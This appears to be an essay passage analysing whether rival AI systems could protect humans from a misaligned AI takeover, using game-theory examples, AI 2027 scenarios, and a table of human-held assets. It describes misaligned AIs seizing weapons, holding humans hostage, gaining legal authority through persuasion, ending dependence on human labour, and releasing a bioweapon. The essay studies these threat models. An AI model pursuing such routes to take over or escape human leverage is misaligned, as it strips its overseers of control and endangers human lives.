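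If each of ten AI systems independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Independence is doubtful, because developers use similar methods and might all make the same mistake. If the systems always succeeded or failed together, ten would be no safer than one. A single aligned system might also face nine unaligned ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that humans could gain influence within a coalition, as small states sometimes do, but warn that a long war among AIs could kill humans as bystanders.

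Partly aligned systems might find allies in one another more easily than misaligned systems would, because they would share a concern for humans. The critic who raised the Cherokee example also made this argument, comparing partly aligned systems to the democracies of the Second World War. The argument is plausible, but its importance depends on how many such systems exist, and today's tests cannot reliably identify them.

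A friendly AI might be able to protect humans without fighting. In the example with 100 to divide, suppose one of the two AIs values human survival at *V*. If it abandons humans, it gets 50. If it goes to war for them, it can expect 40 plus half of *V*, so war is worthwhile only if *V* is above 20, or higher still if it plans to return the humans' share after winning. It could instead offer its rival slightly more than the 40 the rival could expect from a war, and leave humans their 20. It would then keep almost 40 and all of *V*, which is better than abandoning humans once *V* is a little above 10. A deal is therefore better for the friendly AI than a war, provided that the rival keeps its word.

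AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes such a bargain. Elara-3, an aligned American AI, faces two misaligned AIs that have gained control of weapons in other countries. The misaligned AIs estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, so they offer a deal. Elara-3 and the United States would probably win a war, but it would kill a great many people, so Elara-3 accepts. The United States and its allies get Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe, and the other two AIs get the remaining three quarters.

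The two misaligned AIs get more than their strength would justify because Elara-3 cares what happens to people. The concern that makes a rival willing to protect humans also lets its enemies use them as hostages. In the scenario, the people Elara-3 represents do very well, but several other governments fall and a world government led by the United States takes over, much as the surviving Melians came home as subjects of another power.

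The scenario's author thinks an aligned AI would have some advantages in such a contest. It could prove its good intentions more easily because they would be real, and humans would give it more computing power. But it would have to ask permission and avoid doing harm, while its rivals could help criminals or build biological weapons. The author admits choosing the branch where the treaty holds largely because it was easier to model. In the other branch, the misaligned AIs try to take over and there is a world war.

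### What humans could withhold

Neutrals that escaped attack usually had something both powers wanted but neither could easily take by force. Humans have several such assets today.

| What humans control | Why an AI would need it | How it could stop needing it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and their skilled staff | To grow, and to replace worn-out machines | By running factories with robots |
| Electricity and repairs | To keep its data centres working | By building its own power stations |
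| Physical labour | To build anything at all | By making enough robots |
| Legal authority over land, companies and weapons | To expand without a fight | By persuading officials to hand it over |

Like Sweden's iron mines, the chip factories need willing workers. Their cooperation might matter most when AI systems tried to make a deal binding. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the AIs need nearly a year to get enough chips that can run only the treaty's enforcer. For the first few months, before better methods of checking are ready, inspectors have to shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing and cut high-speed cables in the rest. Humans do much of this work and could refuse, but their leverage does not help them because most do not know about the secret part of the agreement and so cooperate.

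In *AI 2027*, too, people give away legal authority before anyone has to seize it. The AIs give excellent advice, the economy booms, and officials approve one request after another. Unlike Sweden's government, which knew what Germany wanted from it, these officials don't know the AIs' goals.

AI systems may not depend on humans for physical work for long. In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo suggested that superintelligent systems could create a robot economy within months by converting car factories, as governments converted factories in wartime. Until there were enough robots, AI systems might coach unskilled workers through the work. These estimates rest on comparisons with existing industry, such as car factories, which produce roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year. Engineers could improve on the estimates now, before superintelligence exists, by measuring how long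 a power station or a chip factory keeps working without people on the site and how quickly that period is growing.

Withholding also requires people to act together, because a threat to cut off an AI's electricity means little if a neighbour will sell it electricity instead. An AI could reward whichever country or company kept supplying it, much as Athens broke up the league that Argos led.

Humans could keep their assets for longer by slowing AI development. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a later scenario by Kokotajlo's team, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a verified deal and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that development would take perhaps a decade instead of one year. Even so, only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, while the economy roughly doubled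 every year. Refusing to work would then be a weak threat, so humans would have to rely on their control of chips and weapons, and on being able to take back what they had handed over.

### Whether help could arrive in time

A willing rescuer can still be too slow, as Mytilene learned when the Spartan fleet arrived a week after the city had surrendered. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of this problem for AI systems. The first strong AI needs some time to prepare an attack. The second starts later, by a lag, and then needs time to prepare its defence. The first one wins if

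attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 6 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the second AI is 60 days behind. Its defence is ready on day 63, long after the attack. If the lag is 15 days and an attack takes 30, the defence is ready on day 18, before the attack, and the second AI survives. A close race between developers therefore makes it more likely that a rival will exist, but it also leaves each developer less time to make its system safe.

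A rival AI that can defend itself may still be unable to defend humans. It could protect its own computers by fixing flaws in their software, but it could not make people immune to a new virus overnight. In the ending of *AI 2027* in which nearly everyone dies, the viruses spread silently until a chemical spray activates them, and most victims die within hours. A rival that learned of the attack only when people began dying could do very little. It would need to have put detectors and medicines in place beforehand, or to have made a credible threat to punish the attacker.

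Part of this can be measured. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite work on computer security suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides spend little, because each is likely to find different flaws, but that defenders may gain it when both spend enough to find nearly all of them. Researchers can already time how quickly AI systems find and repair flaws. Equivalent figures for an epidemic would be better evidence of whether a friendly AI could save anyone, and they would depend heavily on what people had built before the epidemic started.
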